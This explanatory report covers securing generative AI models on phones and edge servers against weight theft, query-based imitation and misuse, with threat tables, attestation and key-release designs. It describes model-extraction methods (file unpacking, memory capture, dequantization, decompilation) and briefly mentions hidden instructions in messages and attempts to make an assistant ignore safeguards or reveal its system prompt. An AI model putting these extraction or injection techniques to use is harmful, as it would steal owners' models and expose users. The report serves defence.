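# Protecting generative AI services in wireless and edge networks against model theft and misuse

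## Where generative models run in a wireless network and what can be stolen

Generative AI models produce text, images, speech or video in response to a request. The best-known kind, the large language model, processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and writes its reply one token at a time. At first these models ran almost entirely in large data centres, and phones only sent requests and received replies. As of late 2026, many phones run smaller models of their own, and mobile operators have begun to install servers for such models inside their networks.

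Each move outward puts something valuable on a machine that the model's owner may not control. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and knows its structure can run it. Training a model takes money, data and skilled people, but copying its weights requires almost none of these. Attackers also target the service around the model to get free computing time, read other users' messages or alter the answers.

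### From the phone to the cloud

A generative model can run on the user's device, on an edge server or in the cloud. The device may be a phone, laptop, car or robot. An edge server is a computer near users, for example at a base station or an operator's local site, that runs services in place of a distant data centre. The cloud consists of large data centres, often far away, with room for the biggest models.

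A phone reaches the other two places through the radio access network, which consists of the antennas, radios and signal-processing computers at and around each cell site. *A Survey on Cloud-Based 6G Deployments* (Atalay, Famili and colleagues, 2026) describes the route in a 5G network. A radio unit beside the antenna turns the phone's signal into digital data. A distributed unit, often close by, schedules transmissions and keeps their timing aligned. A central unit passes the user's data to the user plane function, a gateway that forwards traffic to applications or the internet. Operators can run these functions as software on ordinary servers, so they can put the gateway near the edge of the network or at a central site. An edge server shortens the route only if a gateway is nearby. Otherwise the request travels to the central site and back out to the edge server.

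Edge sites range from locked, staffed buildings to cabinets at the foot of a mast, which are easier to break into. ABI Research (2026) lists core network locations, aggregation points, central offices and cell sites among the places where operators are adding AI servers. The US operator AT&T runs its live deployment in six regional data centres.

A request to a phone assistant may end at any point along this route. Siri AI, which Apple (2026) introduced in June, runs its models partly on the phone and partly on company servers that Apple calls Private Cloud Compute. The phone sends the servers only the queries that are too complex for its own model. Users can export a report of the requests that left their phone, according to SlashGear's *How Much Of Your Personal Data*. Apple's design has no edge tier, but some robot systems do. NVIDIA, which makes the processors, described a demonstration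 with Deutsche Telekom and Agile Robots in which a model on each robot handles perception and movement, a model on an edge server coordinates several robots, and central computers run the large training jobs. That work is still a laboratory trial, according to TelecomTV's *Nvidia boasts greater AI-RAN and AI factory traction with telcos* (2026).

In both cases, each place holds a complete model. Split inference instead divides one model between the device, which runs the first layers, and the server, which runs the rest. Intermediate values travel between the two.

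### Why models move outward

Running generative models on phones protects privacy, cuts costs and removes the need for a network connection. Data that a phone processes by itself never reaches a server. Chen and Iyengar (2025), in *On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM*, add that a local model works offline and has no fee per call, which suits frequent small jobs such as proofreading. The developer spends less on servers because the model runs on the user's chip and battery. Gemini Nano, the model that Google (2026) builds into Android, is already available on over 140 million devices.

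The usual argument for edge servers, that they reduce delay, is weaker than operators and their suppliers suggest. Mavrakis (2026), in *AI grid may be the next telecoms arms race*, puts the network round trip at up to 100 milliseconds. A model needs about 160 milliseconds to read a prompt of 1,000 tokens and several seconds to write its reply, so removing all of the network delay would save a few percent of the wait. Mavrakis also estimates that putting servers at about 13,000 T-Mobile US rooftop cell sites would cost $3.7 billion by 2035, and expects operators to start with the handful of core locations that serve a whole country.

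Some services do need the shorter path. A car at 100 km/h covers 2.8 metres in 100 milliseconds. The need is less clear for spoken conversation. In a test that NVIDIA published, the US operator Comcast ran the same small voice model on four graphics processors, first in one central cluster and then spread over four sites. Under a burst of simultaneous sessions, the distributed version kept its replies within a target of 500 milliseconds. A 100-millisecond network delay would take up a fifth of that time. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the equipment, but it is plausible that speech benefits from the shorter path.

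In October, the Finnish operator Elisa (2026) reported running voice calls, mobile data and video analysis together on one computing platform over its 5G network in Helsinki. In this arrangement, which the industry calls AI-RAN, the computers that process radio signals also run AI models. Elisa cites faster responses and local data handling as its reasons, since footage analysed at the base station stays near the camera. It is putting servers at several network locations and expects commercial AI-RAN services in 2027. T-Mobile US has also completed a first AI-RAN call on its live network, though TechRadar's *This is a wow moment* (2026) notes that the companies involved gave few details of speed or efficiency.

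For a text assistant, supporting more phones may be a better reason to use an edge server than reducing delay. Google's list of phones that support the newest Gemini Nano had seven entries in late August, according to Android Authority's *Want Google’s smartest Gemini features?* (2026). Siri AI needs at least an iPhone 15 Pro. To offer the same assistant on older phones, its owner has to run it elsewhere, possibly on an operator's server.

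### An example assistant

Consider a hypothetical assistant with 3 billion weights that runs on phones and operators' edge servers and passes hard requests to a larger model in the cloud. Apple ships an on-device model of the same size, AFM 3 Core, alongside larger ones on its servers. By 2026, flagship phones could run models of up to roughly 4 billion weights, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

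The company that owns the assistant started from a public base model, which anybody can download, and trained it further on its own examples. This step, called fine-tuning, adjusts the model's weights for a particular job. Google does something similar with its own open model. *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* (Chou and Chang, 2026) explains that Gemma 4 is the foundation of Gemini Nano 4. Fine-tuning a public model costs little, but it leaves the owner with less to keep secret, because a thief already has the base model and lacks only what fine-tuning changed.

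The example assistant also has adapters, small sets of extra weights that specialise a shared model for one feature, such as summarising messages or drafting replies. The common method is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. For a weight matrix W with d rows and d columns, LoRA leaves W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and d columns. The model then computes with W + BA. If d is 2,048 and r is 16, W holds about 4.2 million numbers, while A and B together hold 65,536, one sixty-fourth as many. Phones need adapters because language models take up gigabytes, so several features have to share one model and load their own adapters (Chen and Iyengar). An adapter works properly only with the weights it was trained on, so if those weights are public, a thief needs to steal only the adapter to have the complete product.

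Last comes quantization, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. Training usually leaves weights at 16 bits or more. At 4 bits, each weight can take only 16 different values, and the software rounds it to the nearest. The example assistant then occupies

3,000,000,000 weights × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.5 billion bytes, or 1.5 GB,

against 6 GB at 16 bits. Scaling factors, which the software needs to turn the 16 values back into usable numbers, add a little more. Rounding costs some quality, and the cost grows as the bits run out. The startup PrismML squeezed a model of 27.8 billion weights from about 54 GB to as little as 3.9 GB, Quartz reported, and lost a few percentage points of accuracy, with factual knowledge suffering before reasoning. For a thief, quantization makes the file easier to carry off. It also means that the phone holds only the rounded version. That version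 performs as well as the product itself, but the full-precision copy, a better starting point for further training, stays with the owner.

A phone can also store more of a model than it runs at any moment. Apple's largest on-device model has 20 billion weights in flash storage and loads 1 to 4 billion of them into working memory, depending on the request. An attacker who reads only the working memory during one request gets a fraction of the model, while one who can read and decrypt the storage gets all of it.

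### Hardware that hides the weights

Encryption protects a model file in storage and in transit, but a processor has to decrypt the weights to compute with them. Whoever controls the operating system can then ordinarily read them from memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent this. It is a hardware-isolated part of a processor whose contents the rest of the machine, including the operating system, cannot read. Its speed and memory limit how much of a model can run inside it.

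The owner also needs to verify remotely that the TEE is real and runs the right program. Attestation provides a signed hardware report for this purpose. As the protected software loads, the hardware computes a short fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The owner's server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved version. If both checks pass, it sends the key that unlocks the weights.

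Apple uses these tools to protect users. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes how requests too hard for the phone can now run on NVIDIA processors in Google's data centres, and how Apple devices trust only server software that Apple has cryptographically approved. The user's phone checks a distant server before sending it personal data. The owner of the example assistant needs the reverse check, in which a distant server tests a stranger's phone before sending it a model. Apple does not rely on this kind of hardware alone, partly because of side channels, which unintentionally leak information through timing, power use, electromagnetic emission or message sizes.

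### Copying the file and copying the behaviour

Model theft means obtaining a model's weights, or a working imitation of the model, without permission. Weight theft is the direct route, in which the thief copies or reconstructs the weights. For the example assistant, that could mean copying the 1.5 GB file from a phone or an edge server.

In imitation by queries, the attacker doesn't take the model file, but sends the assistant many requests, collects the answers and trains another model on them, called a surrogate model. The literature also calls this attack model extraction or adversarial distillation. Distillation is a standard and legitimate technique in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. It is adversarial when done without permission. Apple's current models are distilled from Google's Gemini models with Google's cooperation, according to *Large-Model AI for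 Apple Devices* (2026).

A defence against theft of the weights may not prevent imitation, and vice versa. Even if a TEE hides the weights perfectly, it must still return answers, and an attacker needs only those answers to imitate the model. Limiting queries does not help once the weights file has leaked. Phones are hard to defend against both attacks because they store the file and let an attacker query the model locally as often as they like, with no server to count the requests.

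A copy can be judged by its accuracy, which measures how well it does the task, and by its agreement, which measures how often it gives the same answer as the victim model, right or wrong. Suppose the assistant and a surrogate each answer 800 of 1,000 test questions correctly, an accuracy of 80 percent. If the surrogate gives the same wrong answers to the other 200, agreement is 100 percent. If all its mistakes fall on questions that the assistant gets right, the two differ on 400 questions and agreement is 60 percent. In general, for accuracies a and b that add up to at least 1, agreement can lie anywhere between a + b − 1 and 1 − |a − b|. For free-flowing text, where few questions have one right answer, researchers can instead compare which token each model ranks first at each step.

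A rival who wants a cheap product needs an accurate copy. An attacker who wants to use the copy to find inputs that get past the real assistant's safeguards needs one that behaves like the original, because a trick found on the copy works on the original only to the extent that the two models behave alike. The owner can also use shared mistakes as evidence of copying.

A copy's score must be compared with that of the public base model, which anyone can download. Suppose the base model answers 60 percent of the questions correctly, the owner's assistant 80 percent and the attacker's surrogate 75 percent. The surrogate has captured 15 of the 20 percentage points that the owner added. A surrogate that scored 61 percent would have captured only 1 of those points, although its score might look respectable alone.

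### What the owner can lose

The weights are the obvious target for theft, but the example assistant has other parts worth protecting, including its system prompt. The system prompt contains the instructions that the owner places before every user's request to set the assistant's tone, limits and tools.

| Asset | Where it is in the example | What its loss means |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Phones and edge servers; the larger model's weights only in the cloud | Others run or resell the assistant and search it for weaknesses at leisure |
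| Adapters | Beside the weights, as small separate files | A rival gets the skill behind one feature |
| System prompts | Wherever a model runs, in plain text at the moment of use | Rivals copy the design, and attackers learn which rules to get around |
| Users' data | In the memory of whichever machine answers | Harm to users and legal liability for the owner |
| Computing time | Edge servers and the cloud | The owner pays for strangers' requests, and paying users wait |
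| Integrity of the service | Everywhere | Altered weights, adapters or prompts give users wrong or harmful answers under the owner's name |

An owner can revoke a stolen access key within minutes and replace a tampered adapter once somebody notices it, but cannot recall leaked weights or messages. The model copies on phones are the most exposed because every phone carries the same 1.5 GB file. Unless the owner locks or alters each copy differently, a thief has to succeed on only one of them.

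## Deciding which attackers to defend against

No company can protect its assistant against everybody, so it starts with a threat model, a written account of who might attack, what they could reach and which attacks the company will try to stop. *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how to build a threat model around selected data instead of a whole computer system. This suits a generative model because copies of its weights sit on machines that belong to different people.

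### The procedure

The owner first lists the assets and every place that holds them. The table of possible losses above covers most of the example assistant's assets. *SecureInfer* (2025), a design for running language models on phones and similar devices, adds the intermediate values that a model computes. Owners easily forget these because nobody saves them, but anyone who reads them from memory may learn about the prompt or the weights.

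Next, the owner classifies each attacker by what they can reach. A curious student and a rival company can reach the same 1.5 GB file by buying a phone, even if their motives differ. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), sorts attackers into five levels by money and skill. The levels are one person with a few days and $1,000, one professional with several weeks and $10,000, ten professionals with several months and $1 million, and two levels of state operation, with budgets of $10 million and $1 billion. The report puts disloyal employees on the same level as the ten professionals, because defending against either takes a similar investment.

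Then the owner chooses which losses to accept. NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025), a guide to risk management for whole organisations, discusses this choice in terms of risk appetite, roughly how much risk an organisation will take on overall, and risk tolerance, the limit it sets for a particular objective. For model copies on phones, a small calculation helps. Suppose that the chance of somebody extracting the model from any given phone is one in a million per year, that these events are independent, and that 5 million phones carry the same file. The chance of at least one theft in a year is

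1 − (1 − 0.000001)^5,000,000 ≈ 99.3 percent.

Even with very good protection, an owner cannot keep a promise that the phone model will never leak. More realistic goals are to keep the phone model secret until its successor ships, to prevent anyone from obtaining the larger model in the cloud, and to ensure that breaking into one phone exposes only one user's messages.

The remaining steps are ordinary risk management. OWASP's *AI Exchange*, a guide from a software security non-profit, has the owner estimate the likelihood and impact of each threat, decide how to treat it and assign responsibility for it. Responsibility is easy to lose track of in the example because the assistant's owner, the mobile operator and the cloud company each control part of the service.

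### What each attacker sees and wants

The phone's owner can open the device's storage and may be able to take control of its operating system (jailbreaking or rooting). *TZ-LLM* (2025), a system for running language models inside a phone's TEE, treats users as untrusted for this reason. Encrypting the stored model file only slows such an owner down. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025), a study of an Android component that detects sensitive images, points out that someone with privileged access to the running phone can capture the model while the software loads it. The owners who matter are rivals and resellers who buy a phone to extract the weights, adapters and system prompt, since most owners will never try.

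A malicious app runs on somebody else's phone, inside the operating system's sandbox. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026), a study of the small models that Apple builds into its operating systems, found that such an app can load the system models that the sandbox exposes and feed them input, but cannot change system files. An attacker who controls the phone's startup process can change them. When the researchers edited 16 bytes of one weight file on a virtual test iPhone, a model that predicts the user's interactions gave different output for seven of eight test inputs. Someone who wants the weights has little reason to use a malicious app, because buying a phone is simpler and gives more access, so malicious apps mainly threaten users' messages and the assistant's behaviour.

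Strangers can also reach the model without access to the phone by sending the user a message that the model reads. Agyemang and colleagues consider this the weakest attacker position, but the most important one for features such as spam filtering. When they inserted invisible characters into 20 text messages, Apple's filter for Indian English classified 13 of them differently, although the researchers had to use a substitute for one component. Similarly, a generative assistant could follow instructions hidden in a message.

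An edge server's tenants are the operator's customers who run software on the same machine. If the operator separates them properly, each tenant sees its own data and only faint traces of the others, such as a memory access that takes longer because another tenant has just used the same cache. A hostile tenant may want the model's weights or other customers' messages, and has to infer them from these traces, known as side channels, or find a flaw in the separation.

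Without a TEE, the site's operator, or an intruder who takes over the machine, can read the weights and every prompt from memory. Published designs trust the operator to different degrees. *Efficient and Privacy Aware Edge Cloud Collaborative Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) assumes an operator who follows the agreed procedure but may look at whatever passes through the server. *SpliTEE* (2026), which divides a model's work between a TEE and a graphics processor, assumes that the company running the server also owns the weights, so it only has to hide the prompts from that company. The example assistant must hide both weights and prompts, because its owner rents space from a mobile operator. The operator could also cheat by running a model that needs less computation than the agreed one. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) treats such forged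 results as a threat separate from theft.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) studies an attacker who has already broken into a server and must still send a very large model out over its network. At 10 million bits per second, a model with a trillion weights stored at 8 bits each would take about nine days to send, while the example assistant's 1.5 GB would take 20 minutes. A limit on outgoing traffic might therefore expose the theft of the cloud model, but it would hardly slow the theft of the edge copy.

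Some edge sites are also exposed to physical attack. Sen and Dasgupta (2026), in *Trustworthy Edge AI*, warn that attackers can tamper with equipment in public or remote places, extract its keys or install malicious firmware. Many defences do not cover such attacks. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices*, for example, makes the usual assumptions for its type of TEE and excludes side channels, deliberately induced hardware faults and invasive changes to the chip from its threat model. An owner whose servers stand in roadside cabinets needs locks and alarms as well as such a TEE, or should keep the valuable weights elsewhere.

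A radio eavesdropper needs only an antenna near the user. If the link is encrypted, this attacker can't read packets but can still see their timing and size, and can record, replay or alter them. The attacker's target is the users' messages. The model's weights also travel over the radio link when a phone downloads the model, but anyone who wants them can get them more easily from a phone.

A paying customer sees only the assistant's answers but may use them to build an imitation of the model. Customers may also try to persuade the assistant to ignore its safeguards or reveal its system prompt, and some pay with stolen accounts. Published designs do not always cover this attacker. *SpliTEE*, for instance, explicitly excludes copying through queries.

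Suppliers of chips and software can reach every copy of the assistant at once. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated attacks through software suppliers, such as planting malicious code in an open-source component, as feasible even for an amateur with $1,000. Tampering with hardware is much harder for attackers at the two lowest levels because it takes physical access or connections in manufacturing. The experts were judging threats to the design knowledge behind AI systems, but the report takes most of its attack routes from RAND's earlier work on model weights. The public base model also comes from a supplier. OWASP's *AI Security Overview* advises recording who is responsible for each component, since a company that runs somebody else's model still has to check where it came from.

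### Which published attacks work outside the laboratory

Researchers have published many more attacks than any owner can prepare for. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, short for "systematization of knowledge", sort the attacks on phone models by what the adversary controls:

- An input-level adversary controls the data that the model receives, and nothing else.
- A model-level adversary has the model file and can copy or alter it.
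- An execution-level adversary observes or interferes with the model as it runs, for example by reading memory.

Huang and colleagues found that many published attacks rest on strong assumptions. They consider input-level attacks the least practical, because users normally decide what their phone's model receives. Model-level attacks are often more practical, since every buyer receives the model file. Execution-level attacks are practical on the attacker's own phone but much harder on a stranger's.

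They also name an obstacle for each type of attack. Misleading a model with doctored images requires control over its input or a modified app. Planting a hidden trigger is difficult because models on phones are read-only. Tampering with weights requires finding the few that matter among a great many. Attacks that drain the battery work only on some chips. Attackers trying to steal a model may face custom encryption and unusual file formats. They conclude that access to a model file does not by itself let an attacker exploit the system.

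This conclusion needs two adjustments for the example assistant. The reviewed attacks mostly target image classifiers, whose input comes from the user's own camera. An assistant that summarises messages reads text from strangers, so input-level attacks are more practical against it. Custom encryption is also less of an obstacle to a rival who can spend weeks extracting one particular model than to a researcher who wants to extract models from thousands of apps.

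*SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier survey with the same short title, tested the gap between research and practice. The researchers collected about 210,000 Android apps published from 2020 onward and found 16,500 models in them, or 3,000 after removing duplicates. They then chose published attack tools that they could get to work and tried them on these unique models.

| Method | What the attacker does | Result on models from real apps |
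|---|---|---|
| File extraction | Unpacks the app and copies the model file | Worked for 48.81% of all models and 33.83% of unique ones |
| Memory extraction | Captures the decrypted model while the app runs | No complete, usable model from 10 attempts |
| Side channels | Infers the model from memory activity or induced memory errors | Neither of the two tools worked |
| Imitation by queries | Trains a surrogate model on the answers | The tool could not load any of the 8 compatible models |

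The failed attacks are weaker evidence than the successful ones. Some apps in the memory test required a phone number from a particular country or a local bank account before they would run their model, which would not stop a determined thief. One of the side-channel tools supported only four outdated types of hardware. The tool that imitates a model by querying it reached 92 to 94 percent accuracy in its original laboratory setting, so its failure on real apps was due to file formats, and anyone can query a model without loading its file. The tests show that general-purpose tools did not carry over to real apps, but not that a skilled person would fail against one chosen target.

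The result for file extraction is much firmer, since about 1,000 unique models were available to anyone who unpacked the app. Some are probably public models that need no protection. The problem persisted in 2026, when Agyemang and colleagues found readable weights in 368 of the 1,137 Apple model files they examined.

The owner should therefore deal first with attacks that need no special skill, then with attacks on a phone the attacker owns, and only then with attacks that require a position beside the victim. The number of papers about a threat is a poor guide to its priority. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 studies in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* and found that about a quarter of the attack papers concerned theft of intellectual property, compared with half of the defence papers. A third of the attack papers concerned misleading inputs, which no defence paper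 addressed.

### The threat table for the example assistant

The table applies the procedure to the example. "Ease" is a judgement of how easily one capable professional with several weeks and $10,000 could succeed before the owner has put the first defence in place.

| Attacker | Place | Asset | Ease | First defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone's owner | Phone | Weights, adapters, system prompt | Easy | Encrypt the files and release the key only to a phone that passes attestation |
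| Malicious app | Another user's phone | Users' messages, integrity | Moderate | Keep files in the app's private storage and restrict which apps can call the assistant |
| Sender of a message | Any place where the model reads it | Integrity, users' messages | Easy to try, uncertain to succeed | Ask the user before the assistant acts on what it has read |
| Another tenant | Edge server | Users' messages, weights | Hard | Reserve the graphics processor for the assistant |
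| Site operator | Edge server | Weights, users' messages, integrity | Easy | Run the model in a TEE and check it by attestation |
| Intruder at the site | Edge server | The same as for the operator | Moderate | The same TEE, plus locks and prompt software updates |
| Radio eavesdropper | Near the user | Users' messages | Hard to read, easy to observe | Encrypt from the phone to the model, not just over the radio link |
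| Paying customer | Phone, edge server or cloud | Behaviour of the model, system prompt, computing time | Easy to start, slow to finish | Tie requests to accounts and limit them |
| Supplier | Everywhere | All assets | Moderate through software, very hard through chips | Accept only signed versions that the owner has tested |

The ranking also depends on the size of the loss. The phone's owner can get the weights most easily, but only as a rounded copy that the company already expects to lose one day. The site operator can access the messages of every user the server handles, a loss the company has decided not to accept. If the company can afford only one major project, it should encrypt the files on the phones and then spend the money on protecting the edge server.

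### Two common mistakes

Defenses for a model stored on a phone need to treat the phone's owner as a possible attacker. Some developers encrypted their model but put the key in the same app, according to earlier research that Nayan and colleagues cite. This encryption stops only someone who has the model file without the app, and nearly everyone who has the file also has the app. Checks that run inside the app have a similar weakness, because a person who controls the phone can study or remove them. Attackers can also use a stolen copy to prepare attacks on the service out of reach of its detection systems, as OWASP's *Runtime conventional security threats* explains.

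The second is to spend on defenses against exotic attacks while leaving files unencrypted. One attack in the survey by Huang and colleagues uses a power monitor to measure a phone's consumption and infers the model's architecture, meaning the type and arrangement of its layers. This would reveal nothing new about the example assistant, which shares its architecture with its public base model. Encrypting the files protects against a much more likely theft and adds little delay. On a Pixel 6 phone, Nayan and colleagues decrypted a 1 MB model file in 0.02 seconds. The owner should also look for forgotten copies on test servers and in backups. The experts in the RAND study rated exposed passwords and misconfigured systems as usable by attackers at every level, and a forgotten copy may well be the full-precision version.

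## Delivering the model and releasing its key

The owner of the example assistant must deliver the same 1.5 GB file to 5 million phones and every edge server that will run it, but wants only approved devices to open it. The owner signs and encrypts the file, then sends it out. Each device must prove by attestation which software it is running before it receives a decryption key that no other device can use. Later, the owner updates the model or stops renewing the key. Many app developers have not encrypted their models at all, and others have relied on encryption alone.

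### Signing and encrypting the file

A model file needs both encryption and a signature. Encryption keeps anyone who copies the file from reading the weights. The owner signs the file with a private key, and the device checks the signature with the matching public key to detect whether the file has been altered or replaced. An attacker who cannot read an encrypted model may still be able to flip bits in it, run the damaged model and work out the weights from the changed answers. Vandenberghe, Gunn and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs*, block this attack with authenticated encryption, which adds a check value to the file so that decryption fails if any bit has changed.

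The owner can encrypt the model once with a random model key, then encrypt only that key separately for each device. A 128-bit key takes 16 bytes, so the keys for 5 million phones take 80 MB, while 5 million separately encrypted copies of a 1.5 GB model would take 7.5 million GB. Any download server can hold the shared file without being able to read it. The disadvantage is that a single leaked model key can decrypt every copy.

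Encryption should also cover the labels that development tools leave in a model file. Agyemang and colleagues found information about the build process in 463 of the 1,137 Apple model files they examined. All 166 bundles in one format carried a token unique to the build, which outsiders could use to link releases and recognise unannounced Apple models.

Some developers count on the file's format to hide the model. Quantization looks like a disguise because the file then holds only small integers, but the file must also hold a scale s and a zero point z so that the software can use them. As *Breaking SafetyCore* explains, anyone can turn a stored integer q back into an approximate weight w:

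w ≈ s × (q − z)

With s = 0.02 and z = 3, a stored value of 10 becomes a weight of 0.14. Compiling the model into program code does not hide it for long either. The tool REDLC recovered 18 common models from compiled code with 99 percent accuracy, Tsiatsikas and colleagues report, and *NeuroDeX* (2025) describes another such decompiler. Deliberate scrambling helps more. One scrambling tool, DynaMO, cut the share of weights that an attacker could extract from 98.76 to 52.52 percent but used 28.1 percent more working memory, according to Huang and colleagues. If the overhead were the same for the assistant, it would need another 0.4 GB of memory on the phone.

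### How thieves get past encryption

Encrypting the file leaves the weights exposed in memory whenever the model runs. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) calls this threat runtime theft and distinguishes it from theft at rest, which targets stored files and keys.

In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) searched 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the phone. Of these, 602, or 41 percent, shipped their models unencrypted. For the others, the researchers used a deliberately simple attack. They installed an app on their own phone, inserted code into it while it ran, and copied large blocks of memory just before the app released them, when the model was complete and decrypted. They triggered the machine-learning function in 29 of the apps they tested and obtained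 models from 18. The paper gives this share as 66 percent, though 18 out of 29 is 62 percent.

One loan app encrypted its models, packed them into an archive and encrypted the archive too, but the researchers still found the decrypted models in memory. Because suppliers sell the same model to many developers, the 18 successful extractions exposed models used in 347 apps.

Those numbers are old, and the extracted models were at most 20 MB, tiny by current standards. Later attempts had mixed results. Nayan and colleagues tried ten memory extractions in 2024, and all failed. *DeMistify* (Ren, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) succeeded on 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps. Its tool finds the model inside an app, isolates the code that runs it, and generates a script that makes the app run the model on demand. Encryption is little obstacle because the app itself decrypts the model, and Tsiatsikas and colleagues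 note that the method also helps to get past licence checks. The count of 1,250 covers models that the tool could run, which is a weaker result than a readable copy of the weights, but it is enough to use somebody else's model without paying.

Google introduced SafetyCore, an Android service that the Messages app uses to blur nude images, in November 2024. For *Breaking SafetyCore*, three researchers at the security company Skyld extracted its classifier without reading the phone's memory. They searched the service's downloaded files for the characters TFL3, which mark a model in the TensorFlow Lite format. They then converted the model's 8-bit weights back to floating-point numbers and used the result to calculate small changes to an image that mislead the filter. If the service had downloaded the model afresh for every use, an attacker could still have copied it from memory. Most of the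 software that loads and runs models is open source, so an attacker can look up which function receives the decrypted file.

The evidence for generative models is thin. Huang and colleagues found that research on phone models still concentrates on image classification, and *TZ-LLM*, although built for language models, bases its account of the risk on an earlier study of mobile apps. Generative model files are nonetheless widely distributed. Chrome by default downloads Gemini Nano to desktop computers as a multi-gigabyte file named weights.bin, according to Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026). The file may not be readable, so this does not prove that anyone has extracted the weights. But the memory attack does not depend on what the model does, and a 1.5 GB block of memory is easier to spot than a 20 MB one.

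On phones, the operating system, rather than the app, often holds the generative model. Android runs Gemini Nano through a system service called AICore. According to Google's documentation, only a few system packages can connect to AICore, and that list changes only with a full system update. This keeps a malicious app away from the weights, but not a phone's owner who has taken control of the operating system.

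### Sending the file through a mobile network

TLS, the encryption that web browsers use, protects the file between the download server and the device but not at either end, so the owner's encryption has to stay on throughout. The radio link has a separate layer of encryption, which ends inside the operator's network.

Standards for mobile networks add little to this. *Security and Privacy Implications of 3GPP AI/ML Services for 6G* (Sarikaya and Schott, 2025) surveys the work of 3GPP, the body that sets those standards. Two 3GPP technical reports, TR 23.700-80 and TR 23.700-82, study how a network could help applications distribute and train models, for example by telling an application's server about delays or about which phones could take part in training. TR 33.898 works out solutions to one resulting security problem, how to control which outside companies receive such information, since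 some of it reveals users' locations. The proposed solution reuses OAuth 2.0, a general internet standard for access tokens, for authorisation. These reports are studies, but TS 33.501, which is a specification, provides for TLS 1.3 on the interface through which outside companies reach an operator's network functions.

None of these measures protects the weights once they reach the device. The part of the survey closest to the example covers repositories inside the network that would store base models for further training. Sarikaya and Schott say only that the security of the messages there needs investigation. Their document is an individual draft submitted to the IETF, the body that standardises internet protocols, not an agreed standard. It was valid until November 2025 and leaves large language models out of scope. An owner who ships a model now should treat the mobile network as untrusted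 and rely on the file's own encryption and signature. These protections also make it safe to carry the file to an unconnected site on a storage device, which Vandenberghe and colleagues allow for.

### Checking the device before it gets the key

A device cannot use the encrypted model file without the key, so the owner can still refuse a device after it has downloaded the file. An attestation report identifies the software running on the device. Microsoft also asks for provenance, a signed record of where the model file, its adapters and other components came from and how they were made. Neither is enough alone, because an approved program can load a poisoned adapter and a genuine model can run on a compromised machine.

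A signature on an adapter proves who signed it, but not that the computer that produced the adapter was uncompromised. Microsoft therefore treats the build system as another machine that must supply evidence, and extends the chain back to hardware the owner accepts. For the assistant, this means the server that fine-tunes an adapter should produce the same kind of report as the phone that loads it.

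On an edge server, the attestation report has to cover the graphics processor too. Otherwise a site operator who controls the host may be able to read the decrypted weights on their way to that processor, for instance through its driver.

The owner and the site operator also have to agree on who holds the keys. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes a reference design for running one company's model on another's servers. The owner ships encrypted files and lists the approved software fingerprints. A key-release authority checks each attestation report against the list. The platform operator starts the machine but never receives a key. Neither company has to show the other its source code, as long as they agree on the signed files, the fingerprints, the permitted network connections and the logging rules.

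The operator can still switch the machine off, and a dishonest administrator of the key service can defeat the design. The assistant's owner should therefore run the key service itself instead of leaving it to the mobile operator. NVIDIA also lists side channels, physical attacks and flaws in the software that runs the model among the threats the design does not stop.

Some phones will fail the check or lack the hardware for it. Microsoft advises deferring risky operations where the hardware cannot provide acceptable evidence. The assistant's owner can take the milder step of withholding the model from such a phone and answering its requests from an edge server.

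### Keys in the chip and keys from a server

Vandenberghe and colleagues put the secret on the device in advance. Before the device goes to its user, the model's distributor burns a key into write-once fuses in the chip, which only the TEE can read. The TEE does not decrypt the model with this key directly. It calculates

model key = KDF(fuse key, label, context)

where KDF is a standard key-derivation function, and the label and context are short texts that state what the key is for. Different texts give unrelated keys, so the owner can change the encryption scheme later without changing the chip. To start the model, the ordinary operating system passes the encrypted file to the TEE, which checks the signature, derives the key, decrypts the file and runs it. The device never has to contact anybody, which suits machines that start up without an internet connection.

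Only someone who handles the chip before its user can set this up. A phone maker or a company that configures its own edge servers can burn fuses, but an app developer cannot do so on other companies' phones. The design assumes that nobody interferes during setup, and it does not cover physical attacks or side channels. If an owner burned the same key into every chip, a thief who broke one device would gain access to all the files, and the owner could not take back the burned key.

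The prototype worked for small models. Decryption time grew in proportion to file size between 1 and 10 MiB, and an image classifier ran 5.61 percent slower inside the TEE than outside it. The prototype has no graphics acceleration and cannot use several threads at once. The example assistant could borrow its method of handling keys, but not its method of running the model.

Releasing the key from a server suits phones better. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2025) proposes a licence that works on only one device. Once a phone has registered and passed attestation, the vendor's licensing server sends it a token containing the model key, encrypted so that only that phone's hardware can decrypt it. A thief who copies the model file and the token to another phone cannot open the file.

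This proposal protects the model less well once the phone has opened the file. It allows hardware such as a TPM, a security chip found in many PCs, which can guard keys but cannot run a language model. With such hardware, the decrypted weights go into ordinary memory, where the attack that Sun and colleagues used could find them. A device-bound licence stops people from sharing the file, but to keep the weights secret from the device's owner, the model also has to run inside protected hardware.

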